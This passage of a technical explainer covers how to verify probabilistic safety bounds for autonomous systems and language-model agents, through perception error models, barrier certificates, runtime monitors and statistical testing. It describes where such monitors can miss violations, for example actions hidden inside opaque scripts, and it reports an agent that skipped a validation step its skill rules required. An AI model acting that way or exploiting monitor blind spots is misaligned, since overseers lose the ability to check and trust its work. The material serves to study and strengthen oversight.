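Some networks take photographs as input. TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, has 24 layers and receives colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody can divide a space of that size into boxes, or write an equation for the image the camera will take at a given spot. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which TaxiNet failed, and found some that took the plane off the runway. They used these failures to retrain the network. Such a search can show that failures exist, but it doesn't give their probability.

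Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed the images from the model. They treated the camera and TaxiNet as one component that estimates the plane's position and heading, sometimes wrongly. To measure how often it is wrong, they ran the network on 11,108 images for which the true values were known. The results for heading were as follows.

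| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

A second table does the same for five positions across the taxiway. The controller and the plane's movement follow simple rules, so the whole system becomes a small Markov chain. The chain's size depends on the number of positions and headings, not on the size of the network.

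We can calculate the first two steps by hand from the published model. The plane starts on the centreline, heading straight. Misreadings make the controller steer right with probability 26.6%, which leaves the plane to the right of the line and heading right. Another misreading then makes it steer right again with probability 3.7%, which turns the plane by more than 35 degrees and counts as a failure. The risk of turning too far right within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%, and turning too far left adds almost nothing. PRISM calculated the risk for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

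The percentages in the tables are estimates, and some are based on few images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a range for the final risk that accounts for this uncertainty, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, include the uncertainty in the model by giving each error rate as an interval. Their example is a car that brakes when its camera network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute an interval for the detection rate in each bin. They make the intervals wide enough that, with high probability, all of them contain the average rate for their bin. They then widen each interval further, because the detection rate changes between the near and far ends of a bin. The model checker assumes the worst values the intervals allow.

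In a test with a known detection rate, the resulting range contained the observed frequency of safe stops for every bin width. Without the second widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. The method calculates the amount of widening from a logistic curve fitted to the data. The true detection rate in this test was also a logistic curve, which favoured the method. The team also applied the method to a real detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA.

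### When one error follows another

The taxiing model draws a new error at every step, regardless of the previous one. Real images taken a moment apart show the same tarmac in the same light, so an error in one image is likely to recur in the next. Suppose a network misreads 10% of images and a plane leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. The probability that three given images are all wrong is 0.1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if the same error persists through all three. The error table is the same in both cases.

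The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, which checks values inside the network and rejects an image if they look suspicious. About 18% of the images failed the check. After a failure the system takes another image, and in the published model it stops retrying after ten failures in a row. If the images were independent, this would happen about three times in 100 million, but a dirty lens could make it happen every time.

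In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much lasting conditions, such as lighting, matter for the same taxiing system. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They built a separate error table for each lighting condition and computed the worst-case risk over two stretches of 20 steps, requiring the plane to start centred and straight with probability at least 90%.

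| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the result of using a single table for all the images. It is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the correct value for a dark one. Separate tables correct for lighting, but the model still treats errors within each stretch as independent. It therefore doesn't account for a worn patch of centreline that misleads the network for several images in a row.

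The order of bright and dark stretches is usually unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. Suppose the probabilities of the plane's position and heading satisfy some condition at the start of a stretch. If every kind of stretch then has a risk of at most ε, and the probabilities for the planes that survive it satisfy the condition again, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 5% and ten stretches, this bound is about 40%, though the true risk may be much lower.

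Intervals for the error rates can allow for some dependence between errors, provided that the chance of an error stays within its interval whatever happened before. If one error raises the chance of the next from 10% to 90%, an interval wide enough to cover both is too wide to be useful. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses no error rates. It assumes that the network's estimates in the taxiing system can be arbitrarily wrong, so it doesn't matter whether errors are independent. But as Watson and colleagues point out, methods that place requirements on the network can't quantify the risk when the network fails to meet them.

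New surroundings can change the error rates as well. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the new surroundings to compute the probability that the rates there still lie within the model's intervals. The guarantee therefore has two numbers, the risk in the model and the probability that the model still applies.

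### A function that never rises on average

The certificate in the previous section was a list with one number for each state. For a machine with continuous states it is a function V, which assigns a number to every possible state. Feng, An and Xu (2026), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, extend this classical kind of certificate to use observations made during a run. Without observations, the conditions for a bound p are:

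- V is never negative.
- V is at most p in every initial state.
- V is at least 1 in every bad state.
- In every other state, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

Control engineers call such a function a *barrier certificate*. The values of V along a run form a *supermartingale*, a random sequence that never rises on average.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which is easiest to understand through gambling. Suppose someone enters a casino with one cent, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or favour the house. The chance that they ever have a dollar is at most 1%, no matter which games they play or for how long.

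To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing once the fortune reaches a dollar. Stopping doesn't make the games any better, so the average fortune after n rounds is still at most one cent. The fortune is never negative, and it is at least a dollar if the gambler has stopped, so the average is at least one dollar times the probability of having stopped. That probability is therefore at most 1%. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. In general, if V starts at v, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most v. V is at least 1 in every bad state, so the probability of entering one is at most v, which is at most p.

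The list that proved the database agent's 1% bound in the previous section meets these conditions. It had 0.1 for "exposed", but 0.06 proves the same bound:

working: 0.89 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.0095 ≤ 0.01

exposed: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 ≤ 0.06

With the other values fixed, the value for "exposed" can be any number from 0.0595 to 0.11. This tolerance is useful when the values come from an approximation, such as a neural network.

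A single formula can do the same for infinitely many states. For example, suppose a robot follows a line, and at each step its distance d from the line halves with probability 0.8 and doubles with probability 0.2. A distance of one metre or more is bad. Let V = d², with d in metres. The average after one step is 0.8 × d²/4 + 0.2 × 4d² = d², so V never rises on average. If the robot starts 10 centimetres from the line, V is 0.01 and the risk is at most 1%. The simpler function V = d also meets the conditions, but gives a bound of 10%. The true risk is 1/256, or about 0.4%, so both bounds are correct, but a poorly chosen function gives a weaker one.

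For a machine that runs forever and can always still fail, the bound needs a finite horizon, and V may then rise a little. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the risk within k steps is at most its initial value plus c × k, because V plus c times the number of steps left never rises on average. Suppose the database agent starts a new task as soon as it finishes one. With V = 0 for "working" and "finished", 0.05 for "exposed" and 1 for "bad", the largest average rise is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the risk within 20 steps is at most 1%. For 1,000 steps, the same V gives a bound of 50%. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops further conditions for finite horizons.

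### Training the certificate

For most machines controlled by a network, nobody can guess a suitable formula for V. One solution is to train a second neural network to serve as V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) surveys this approach, which uses two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner picks sample states and adjusts the weights of V until the conditions hold at those states. For instance, it adds a penalty whenever V is too low in a bad state or rises on average. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and continues training. If the verifier proves that none exists, V is a certificate and Ville's inequality applies.

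The proof doesn't depend on how the learner found V, so bad training can waste time but can't produce a false bound. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that a trained V guarantees nothing without the verifier's proof.

Verification is hard because it has to cover infinitely many states. One approach is to check a grid of points and limit how steeply V can change between them. If V falls on average by a clear margin at a grid point, it can't rise on average at nearby states. Requiring this margin loosens the proven bound. For the robot, V = d² would give a bound of 1%, but its average stays exactly the same, which leaves no margin. With V = d^1.5 the average falls by about 15% per step, but the bound is 3.2%. Close to the line even this margin shrinks to zero, so the verifier needs a separate argument there.

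The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of state variables, or dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points, a pole on a cart with four needs 100 million, and a machine with six needs a trillion. Constraint solvers avoid the grid, but they also slow down as dimensions are added. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) says that some solvers report false counterexamples, which cause extra rounds of training. It also describes a 2025 method that checks the conditions region by region for machines that move in continuous time under a fixed controller. All of that method's examples have two dimensions.

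Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, try to get the certificate from reinforcement learning. Many training methods already estimate a *value function*, the total reward that a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards counting less. If the policy earns its reward for reaching a goal, the value rises on average as the goal gets closer, so a constant minus the value falls on average, as a certificate should. They proved that this also works for continuous states, given suitable rewards and a limit on the expected time to reach the goal.

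The experiments used a grid world small enough to compute the value function exactly and confirm the results with PRISM. A learned value function would still need a verifier. The certificates also prove only that a policy meets its requirement with probability 1. They don't yet prove a bound, such as 1%, on the probability of failure for a policy that sometimes fails.

Random sampling can replace the full check, and some sampling methods need no more samples in high dimensions than in low ones, according to *Training with Hard Constraints*. But the guarantee is weaker, typically that, with high confidence, the conditions fail in at most a small share of the states. Ville's inequality requires the conditions to hold in every state that a run can visit before V reaches 1, and the exceptions may be exactly the states that lead to a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes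 another option, which is to sample complete runs and bound the share that become unsafe. This avoids the problem of exceptional states, but it tests the controller instead of proving the bound.

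## What can a monitor conclude from the part of a run it has seen?

Computing or proving a bound requires a model, and for many AI agents nobody has a good enough one. A monitor can instead observe the agent as it runs, but what we can conclude from its verdicts depends on whether the requirement concerns only the observed run or all possible runs.

### Rules about a single run

The rule "never delete live data" has no probability attached. If the agent breaks it by deleting live data in step 7, nothing that happens later can change that. In 1977, Leslie Lamport introduced the name *safety property* for a requirement that something bad never happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later gave the exact definition. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which the violation is certain, however the run continues.

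A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the agent eventually sends a report". Every prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies the property, so no prefix can refute it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on runs is a safety property and a liveness property joined by "and". For instance, "send a report without ever deleting anything" combines "never delete" with "eventually send a report".

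*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines three possible verdicts for a monitor of such rules. The verdict is "violated" if every continuation of the prefix breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation keeps it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The first two are final. The table shows which verdicts a prefix of an endless run can lead to.

| Rule | Can a prefix refute it? | Can a prefix confirm it? |
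|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes live data | yes, with a deletion | no |
| The agent deletes no live data in its first 20 steps | yes, with an early deletion | yes, after 20 clean steps |
| The agent eventually sends a report | no | yes, with the report |
| The agent eventually answers every request | no | no |

After a million steps without a deletion, a monitor still can't conclude that the rule "never delete" holds, because the agent could delete something in the next step. If the rule is limited to k steps, the monitor can conclude whether it held once those steps are over.

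"Every continuation" means every conceivable sequence of states, including many that this agent would never produce. A monitor with a model of the agent can rule some of these out. In the database example, the model shows that an agent in the state "finished" stays there, so the monitor can report that "never delete" is satisfied as soon as the task ends. Without the model, it cannot rule out that the agent will start again.

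A monitor can compute its verdicts by rewriting the rule after each step so that it describes only what remains to be done. "Answer within five steps" becomes "answer within four steps", and then three. The monitor gives a final verdict when the remaining rule is true of every run or false of every run. Amjad and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that this technique gives the right verdicts. It needs a program that recognises when the remaining rule has become trivially true or false. A complete test for this can be slow, so practical monitors may use a quicker one that misses some cases.

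### Rules that never get a verdict

The last rule in the table is common, but a monitor is useless for it. Whatever has happened so far, the agent may answer every pending and future request, or it may receive one more request and ignore it forever, so the verdict always stays "inconclusive". Adding a deadline helps again, because "answer every request within five steps" is a safety property that a single late answer refutes.

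Researchers call a rule *monitorable* if a monitor can do something useful with it, but they disagree about how much the monitor must do. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) arranges the competing definitions in a hierarchy. The weakest useful definition requires that at least one prefix lead to a final verdict. A stricter one requires that a final verdict remain possible after every prefix. An even stricter one requires the monitor to catch either every violation or every satisfaction.

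The rule "never delete live data, and eventually send a report" meets the middle definition, because a deletion at any time would refute it. But it fails the strictest one, because an agent that works forever without deleting anything or sending a report breaks the rule, and no prefix of its run shows the violation. Under all of these definitions, a monitor must be *sound*, meaning its final verdicts are never wrong.

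### Rule-based monitors for language-model agents

Several recent monitors for AI agents check rules of this kind. Agents often load *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, and a skill's documentation usually contains rules in ordinary language. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces these rules. In one example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates how the camera moved, then uses this estimate to pick out the objects that moved independently. The rules require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but in a recorded run the agent skipped the validation. Each of its actions looked harmless, and the final output passed the format check, so a filter that examines one action at a time would have missed the violation.

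VIGIL keeps the whole prefix as a list of events. Before each new action, a constraint solver checks whether adding it to the prefix would break a rule. In the dashcam run, the violation is the step that uses the estimate before any event has validated it. Prohibitions ("never do this") and preconditions ("do this only after that") are safety properties, so VIGIL can decide them on the prefix. It checks obligations ("after this, do that at some point") only when the run ends, because then no continuations are left and even a liveness property has a definite answer.

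On 152 runs with known labels, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver makes no mistakes about the events it receives, so the errors must come from elsewhere. The language model that translates the rules from ordinary language into formulas may get some wrong. The record of events may also be incomplete, because it contains the agent's tool calls but not what happens inside an opaque script.

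*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) covers agents whose developers have laid out the possible steps as a graph. The program turns each rule into a small automaton, similar to the one that counted risky commands in the database example. The automaton can monitor a run as it happens. The program can also combine the automaton with the graph before deployment and search every path for a violation, which takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows that the team wrote as test cases, 55% violated a policy that required a human approval step.

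Searching the graph shows whether a violation is possible, which amounts to checking a bound of zero. The graph has no probabilities, so the agent might take a path that leads to a violation in every run or in one run out of a million.

### Why one run cannot settle the bound

A monitor that sees one deletion can conclude that the agent broke the rule "never delete", but not that it exceeds the company's bound of 1%. The database agent meets that bound even though it deletes data in about one of every 201 tasks. A run without a deletion doesn't show that an agent meets the bound either, because an agent that deletes data in half of its tasks, fifty times the permitted risk, still gets through the other half without deleting anything.

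However long the monitor watches, its verdict on the bound is "inconclusive" unless the bound is zero or one. If the prefix ends with a deletion, the machine could be one that goes through exactly these steps in 0.5% of its runs and shuts down immediately in the rest, which meets the bound. It could also be one that goes through these steps in every run, which violates the bound, and the monitor can't tell which of the two it is watching. A prefix without a deletion is also inconclusive, because one machine could always stop for good after these steps and another could always go on to delete everything. A single deletion refutes a bound of zero, and no system can violate a bound of one.

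### Refuting the bound on the tree of runs

Finite evidence can refute the bound if it describes the tree of all possible runs, with the probability of each branch. Katoen and colleagues extend Alpern and Schneider's definitions from runs to such trees. A prefix of a tree is its first few levels. A requirement is a safety property of trees if every tree that violates it has a prefix that guarantees the violation, whatever the later levels are.

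"The probability of reaching a bad state is at most p" is a safety property in this sense. If the true probability is higher than p, then some finite set of paths to a bad state has a total probability above p, because a sum of infinitely many positive numbers can exceed p only if some finite part of it does. This set is a finite counterexample.

For example, the three shortest paths to a deletion refuted a bound of 0.1% for the database agent. Their probabilities are 0.0005, 0.000445 and 0.000396, which add up to 0.1341%. The first two add up to only 0.0945%, so the third is needed to exceed the bound. Any agent whose tree contains these three paths with these probabilities violates the bound, whatever it does in the rest of the tree.

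"Less than p" is not a safety property, because an agent can violate it without any finite part of its tree proving the violation. The agent's risk is exactly 1/201, so it violates the requirement "less than 1/201". But the probabilities of the bad paths in any finite part of the tree add up to slightly less than 1/201. After 100 levels, the sum is still about 0.00000016 short. Each finite part could also belong to a different agent that deletes nothing from then on and satisfies the requirement. In practice the difference between "at most" and "less than" hardly matters, so an engineer can write "at most" and be sure that every violation has a finite proof.

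A minimum probability can be harder to refute. For example, "The agent sends a report with probability at least 90%" is a liveness property of trees. No finite part of the tree can refute it, because every branch could still lead to a report later.

A finite part of the tree can't confirm "at most p" either without extra knowledge about the unexplored branches, since they might all lead to deletions. Interval iteration proved the 1% bound for the database agent in 51 rounds, which correspond to 51 levels of the tree. This worked because a finished task stays finished in the model, and the runs still unfinished at that level had too little total probability to raise the probability of a deletion above 1%.

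A monitor observes individual runs, not the tree or its probabilities. If it records three runs that happen to follow the three shortest paths, those runs show that the paths exist. Its observations would be the same if each path had a probability of one in a billion.

### Does it help to let the monitor make mistakes?

A sound monitor never gives a wrong final verdict. In *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues show mathematically that relaxing this requirement, so that a monitor only has to be right on average, does not let it handle more rules on a random system.

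A weaker condition applies to monitors that have no model of the system. For every Markov chain the monitor might be watching, the probability that it accepts a run must be no higher than the probability that a run satisfies the rule, and the probability that it rejects a run must be no higher than the probability that a run violates the rule. In principle, such a monitor could wrongly accept some runs and offset this by failing to accept others.

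Every monitor that meets the weaker condition is also sound in the ordinary sense. Suppose a monitor accepts a run that breaks the rule. Some Markov chain produces only that run. On that chain, the monitor accepts with probability 1, but the probability of satisfying the rule is 0, so the monitor fails the condition. Allowing the two probabilities to differ by a fixed factor doesn't help, since no factor turns 0 into 1. The corresponding result holds for the requirement that a monitor catch every violation. The same rules are therefore monitorable with and without probabilities. Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitoring more rules requires letting the monitor act randomly or giving it some information about the system.

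The result depends on requiring the monitor to work on every Markov chain. A monitor for one particular database agent doesn't have to work on a chain built to defeat it, so a model of that agent becomes valuable.

Ordinary verdicts from many runs can also give an estimate of the probability of a violation. If someone can restart the system from its initial state and the monitor reaches the right verdict on every run, the estimate is the share of runs the monitor rejects. The property "no deletion in the first 20 steps" works well because every run gets a verdict within 20 steps.

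A rule without a deadline may leave some runs undecided, but two monitors can still bracket the probability of a bad event. For the database agent, both could stop watching each task after 20 steps. One would count only the deletions, which underestimates the risk, and the other would also count unfinished tasks as deletions, which overestimates it. Both counts vary by chance, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs.

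### What several runs can prove without statistics

Some rules concern what a system is able to do in a given state. For example, a rule might forbid a server from being able to both accept a query and close the connection when it starts up. A run that begins with a query and a run that begins by closing the connection together show that the server breaks this rule, because both actions are possible in the same state. Neither run shows this on its own.

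Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, determined which rules of this kind a monitor can refute by collecting several runs. The main difficulty is making sure that the runs were in the same state when they diverged. Suppose the rule is about what the server can do after a query, and the server replies in one run but allocates more memory in another. The query may have put the server into a different internal state in each run, with each state allowing only one of these actions, in which case the server hasn't broken the rule. The monitor therefore needs assurance that the same recorded actions always lead to equivalent states. For a language-model agent, this is plausible if the record includes all the text in the context window and the environment is the same, but doubtful if the record contains only tool calls.

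The form of a rule determines the minimum number of runs needed to refute it. Roughly, each "or" adds one. The server rule amounts to "it can't accept a query, or it can't close the connection", so refuting it takes at least two runs. In practice it may take many more, because the monitor can't make the server take the other action. Some rules can't be refuted however many runs the monitor collects. If the rule is that the server must be able to accept a query, a thousand runs without one don't refute it, because the server might accept one in the next run.

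These results contain no probabilities. Two runs can prove that two actions are possible, but not how likely either is. They can refute a bound of zero with certainty, but testing a bound of 1% requires counting how often the bad event occurs across runs.

### When one long run is enough

A single run can provide statistical evidence if it keeps returning to the same situations. Suppose the company restores its data after every deletion and the agent then carries on with the next task, so that one endless run contains thousands of tasks. Suppose also that only two models are possible. An exposed agent deletes data with probability 5% in the first, as in the original table, and 10% in the second.

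The monitor can compare the two models by dividing the probability of its observations under the second by their probability under the first. A deletion doubles this ratio because it is twice as probable under the second model. An exposure without a deletion multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. After 100 exposures with ten deletions, the ratio is about 8 to 1. After 1,000 exposures with 100 deletions, it is almost a billion to one. The agent becomes exposed about once in ten tasks, so 1,000 exposures would take around 10,000 tasks.

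Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, studied the general problem, in which a monitor is given two complete models and sees the outputs of one run but not its states. They give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether the monitor can tell the two models apart with arbitrarily small error. If it can, the error falls exponentially with the number of observations, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes only about twice as many observations.

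One monitor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio in favour of the faulty model reaches a set value, such as 100 to 1. If the system follows the faulty model, the alarm eventually goes off with probability 1. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm when the system follows the other model is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality, because the ratio then behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

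The original database agent, which stops after one task, doesn't give the monitor this opportunity. In 10 out of 11 tasks it never becomes exposed, and these runs are equally probable under both models, so one run isn't enough for any monitor to tell the models apart reliably. Many separate runs would be enough, because a monitor that can restart the system can exploit any difference in output probabilities. In either case, the monitor's conclusion is reliable only if one of the two models is correct. If the true rate were 7%, the monitor might still favour one of them overwhelmingly.

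Fairness monitors don't need candidate models with known probabilities. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that decides on loan applications one at a time. The monitor estimates the difference in approval rates between two groups. After each decision, it reports an interval for the true difference, with a confidence level, and the interval shrinks as the run goes on. Each update takes less than a millisecond.

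A 95% confidence level can have two meanings. With a pointwise guarantee, the interval at any one chosen moment contains the true value with probability at least 95%. With a uniform guarantee, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals, including future ones, contain the true value. Uniform intervals are wider, but anyone who plans to raise an alarm at the first suspicious interval needs them, because among thousands of pointwise intervals, some will probably miss the true value by chance.

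These monitors need relatively few assumptions if they can see the full state of the system. If they see only part of it, Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system has already settled into its long-run behaviour, and that someone can supply a limit on how long its past affects it. An agent that its developers update every few weeks may never settle. The approach also works only for systems that can keep running after a failure, so it can be used for a bank's decisions but may not work for car crashes, since the first crash may end the run.

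### The risk from now on

A monitor that has a model of the system can compute the *conditional risk*, which is the probability of reaching a bad state later, given the prefix so far. A *predictive monitor* warns when this risk is too high. For the database agent, the conditional risk is 0.5% at the start of a task and rises to 11/201, or about 5.5%, when the agent enters "exposed". If the risky command doesn't lead to a bad state and the agent returns to work, the risk falls back to 0.5%. It falls to zero when the task ends.

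The conditional risk of 5.5% is far above the company's limit of 1%, but the agent still meets its bound. The bound limits the risk at the start of a run, which is an average over everything that can happen next, so a few prefixes can have a high risk if many others have a low one. One step after "working", the average conditional risk is (0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 + 0.10 × 0)/201, which is still 1/201.

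The warning threshold is therefore chosen separately from the bound. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor warns whenever the agent becomes exposed. In 1,000 tasks, about 91 trigger at least one warning and five end in a deletion. Every deletion comes after a warning, but about 95% of the tasks with a warning end without a deletion. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor would not warn until the data were gone, because the risk goes straight from 5.5% to 100%.

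A single warning is no evidence against the bound, but frequent warnings over many runs can be, because the bound also limits how often they occur. The conditional risk never rises on average, so Ville's inequality implies that if a system meets a bound of p, the conditional risk reaches a threshold t in at most a fraction p/t of runs. With a bound of 1% and a warning threshold of 5%, the monitor should warn in at most 20% of runs. If it warned in 40% of runs over a long period, either the system would be violating its bound or the monitor's model would be wrong.

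Often the monitor can't observe the state directly. Suppose its detector flags 90% of exposed steps and 2% of working steps. The agent was working at the previous step, and the detector flags the current one. The probability that the agent became exposed and was flagged is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the probability that it kept working and was flagged is 0.89 × 0.02 = 0.0178. The agent is therefore exposed with probability 0.009/0.0268, or about 34%, and the conditional risk is about 2.2%. A monitor with a 5% threshold would not raise an alarm, although the same threshold worked well when the monitor could observe the state.

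If the model also contains open choices, the monitor has to consider the worst policy that fits the observations. Aceto and colleagues describe two algorithms by Junges and colleagues for this case. One tracks every probability distribution over states that could currently be correct, of which there can be exponentially many. The other uses model checking and runs in polynomial time. Both need the full MDP.

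For a machine with continuous states, a barrier certificate can replace the exact calculation, because its value in the current state is an upper bound on the conditional risk. The line-following robot had the certificate V = d², so if it has drifted 40 centimetres from the line, its risk of ever reaching one metre is at most 16%. The true risk is 1/16, or about 6%, so a monitor that uses this certificate will sometimes warn too early, but never too late.

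Other predictive monitors learn from examples. Aceto and colleagues mention Phan and others, who trained neural networks to recognise when a machine could still reach an unsafe state, and Bortolussi and others, whose later version adds statistical guarantees on the prediction error. ProbGuard instead computes its predictions from a learned Markov chain.

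## How many test runs does it take to establish the bound?

A company with no model of its agent can run the agent many times and count the failures. *Statistical model checking* does this with a program that generates complete, independent runs and records whether each one reached a bad state. The program then uses the count to compute an *upper confidence limit*, a value that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the bound.

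The runs can come from a simulation or from a real system that the testers can restart. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simulation needs only a small, fixed amount of memory, because the program never stores the set of all states. The number of runs depends on the bound, the confidence level and how far the true risk lies below the bound. It doesn't depend on the size of the system, so state explosion is no obstacle.

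### A record without failures

If an agent deletes data with probability p in each task, the probability that it completes n independent tasks without a deletion is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this first falls below 5% at n = 299. An agent that violates the company's bound of 1% therefore has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 tasks without a deletion. If the company accepts only agents that do so, its test has a confidence level of 95%.

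In general, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Bound per run | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

A bound ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

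The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a particular agent is safe. If the company tests only agents with a risk of 2%, about one in 420 will pass, and every one that passes violates the bound.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 299 tasks come from ten sessions, and a flawed instruction at the start of a session ruins every task in it. The company then has ten independent observations, and ten clean sessions only show that the risk is below 26%.

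### When some of the runs fail

The test can continue after the agent deletes data. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for calculating an upper limit on the risk from the number of failures observed. The limit is the risk at which the agent would have exactly a 5% chance of doing as well as it did, or better. If the agent deletes data in five of 1,000 tasks, the observed rate is 0.5% and the upper limit is 1.05%, so it narrowly fails to meet a 1% bound.

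Clopper and Pearson's method achieves at least its stated confidence level whatever the true risk is. Budde and colleagues found that many tools for statistical model checking use methods that don't. One is the common textbook interval, which relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for rare events. If the bad event never occurs in testing, this interval runs from 0 to 0, even after only three runs. Other tools use a 1959 inequality by Okamoto, which is correct but needs far more runs. Proving a bound of 1% with it takes almost 15,000 runs without a bad event, compared with 299 for Clopper and Pearson's method.

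A safe agent can easily fail a short test. The database agent has a true risk of 1/201, about half the permitted 1%, but its chance of completing 299 tasks without a deletion is only (200/201)^299, or 22.5%. Even the version that always asks for a review, with a risk of about 0.1%, passes only 74% of the time. Longer tests that tolerate some deletions pass such agents more often. Every test in the next table has a confidence level of 95%.

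| Deletions allowed | Runs | Chance that the database agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 58% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |
| 17 | about 2,550 | 91% |

The closer the true risk is to the bound, the more runs the company needs to tell them apart. To have a 95% chance of passing the 299-run test, the company needs an agent with a risk of at most one in 5,800.

### Looking at the results early

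The company must choose a row of that table before testing begins. Suppose it instead plans for 299 runs, sees one deletion and extends the test to 473 runs, where one deletion is acceptable. After a second deletion, it extends the test to 628 runs, where two are acceptable. If the agent's risk is just over 1%, each test on its own would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, but the three together pass it about 9% of the time because it gets three chances. If the company can keep extending the test indefinitely, an agent whose risk is close enough to 1% will almost certainly pass eventually.

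One correction is to divide the permitted error among the looks at the results. With three looks, each gets 1.67%, and the first requires 408 clean runs. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method, which uses part of the permitted error for a rough first estimate and then calculates from it how many more runs are needed.

In a *sequential test*, the company can check the results after every run. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A clean run multiplies the score by 0.995/0.99, and a deletion halves it. The score is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, comparing a risk of 0.5% with a risk of 1%. If the true risk is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The company can therefore stop and accept the agent as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 595 runs if all of them are clean, and each deletion adds about 138 more.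 The database agent eventually passes with probability 1, after about 1,900 runs on average.

Testing several versions of an agent creates the same problem. If the company gives the 299-run test to 20 versions, all with a risk just over 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying language models with safety filters, gives each configuration its own share of the permitted error. With equal shares, each of the 20 versions would need 597 clean runs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses the related problem of tuning a system on the same examples that are later used to certify it. It uses one set of examples to generate candidate prompts for a filter, a second to certify and select them, and a third for the final evaluation.

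### Runs that may never end

Each test run stops at the deadline if the horizon is finite. Otherwise, the program has to determine when a run that has been harmless so far can no longer lead to the bad event.

At each step, the standby agent from the section on model checking has a one-in-ten-million chance of deleting data and the same chance of shutting down, so the risk that it eventually deletes data is 50%. After a million steps, 9% of its runs have ended in a deletion, 9% in a shutdown, and 82% are still waiting. If the testers count the waiting runs as safe, they estimate the risk at about 9%, which is far too low. If they count them as deletions, they get a valid upper limit of about 91%, which is too high to be useful.

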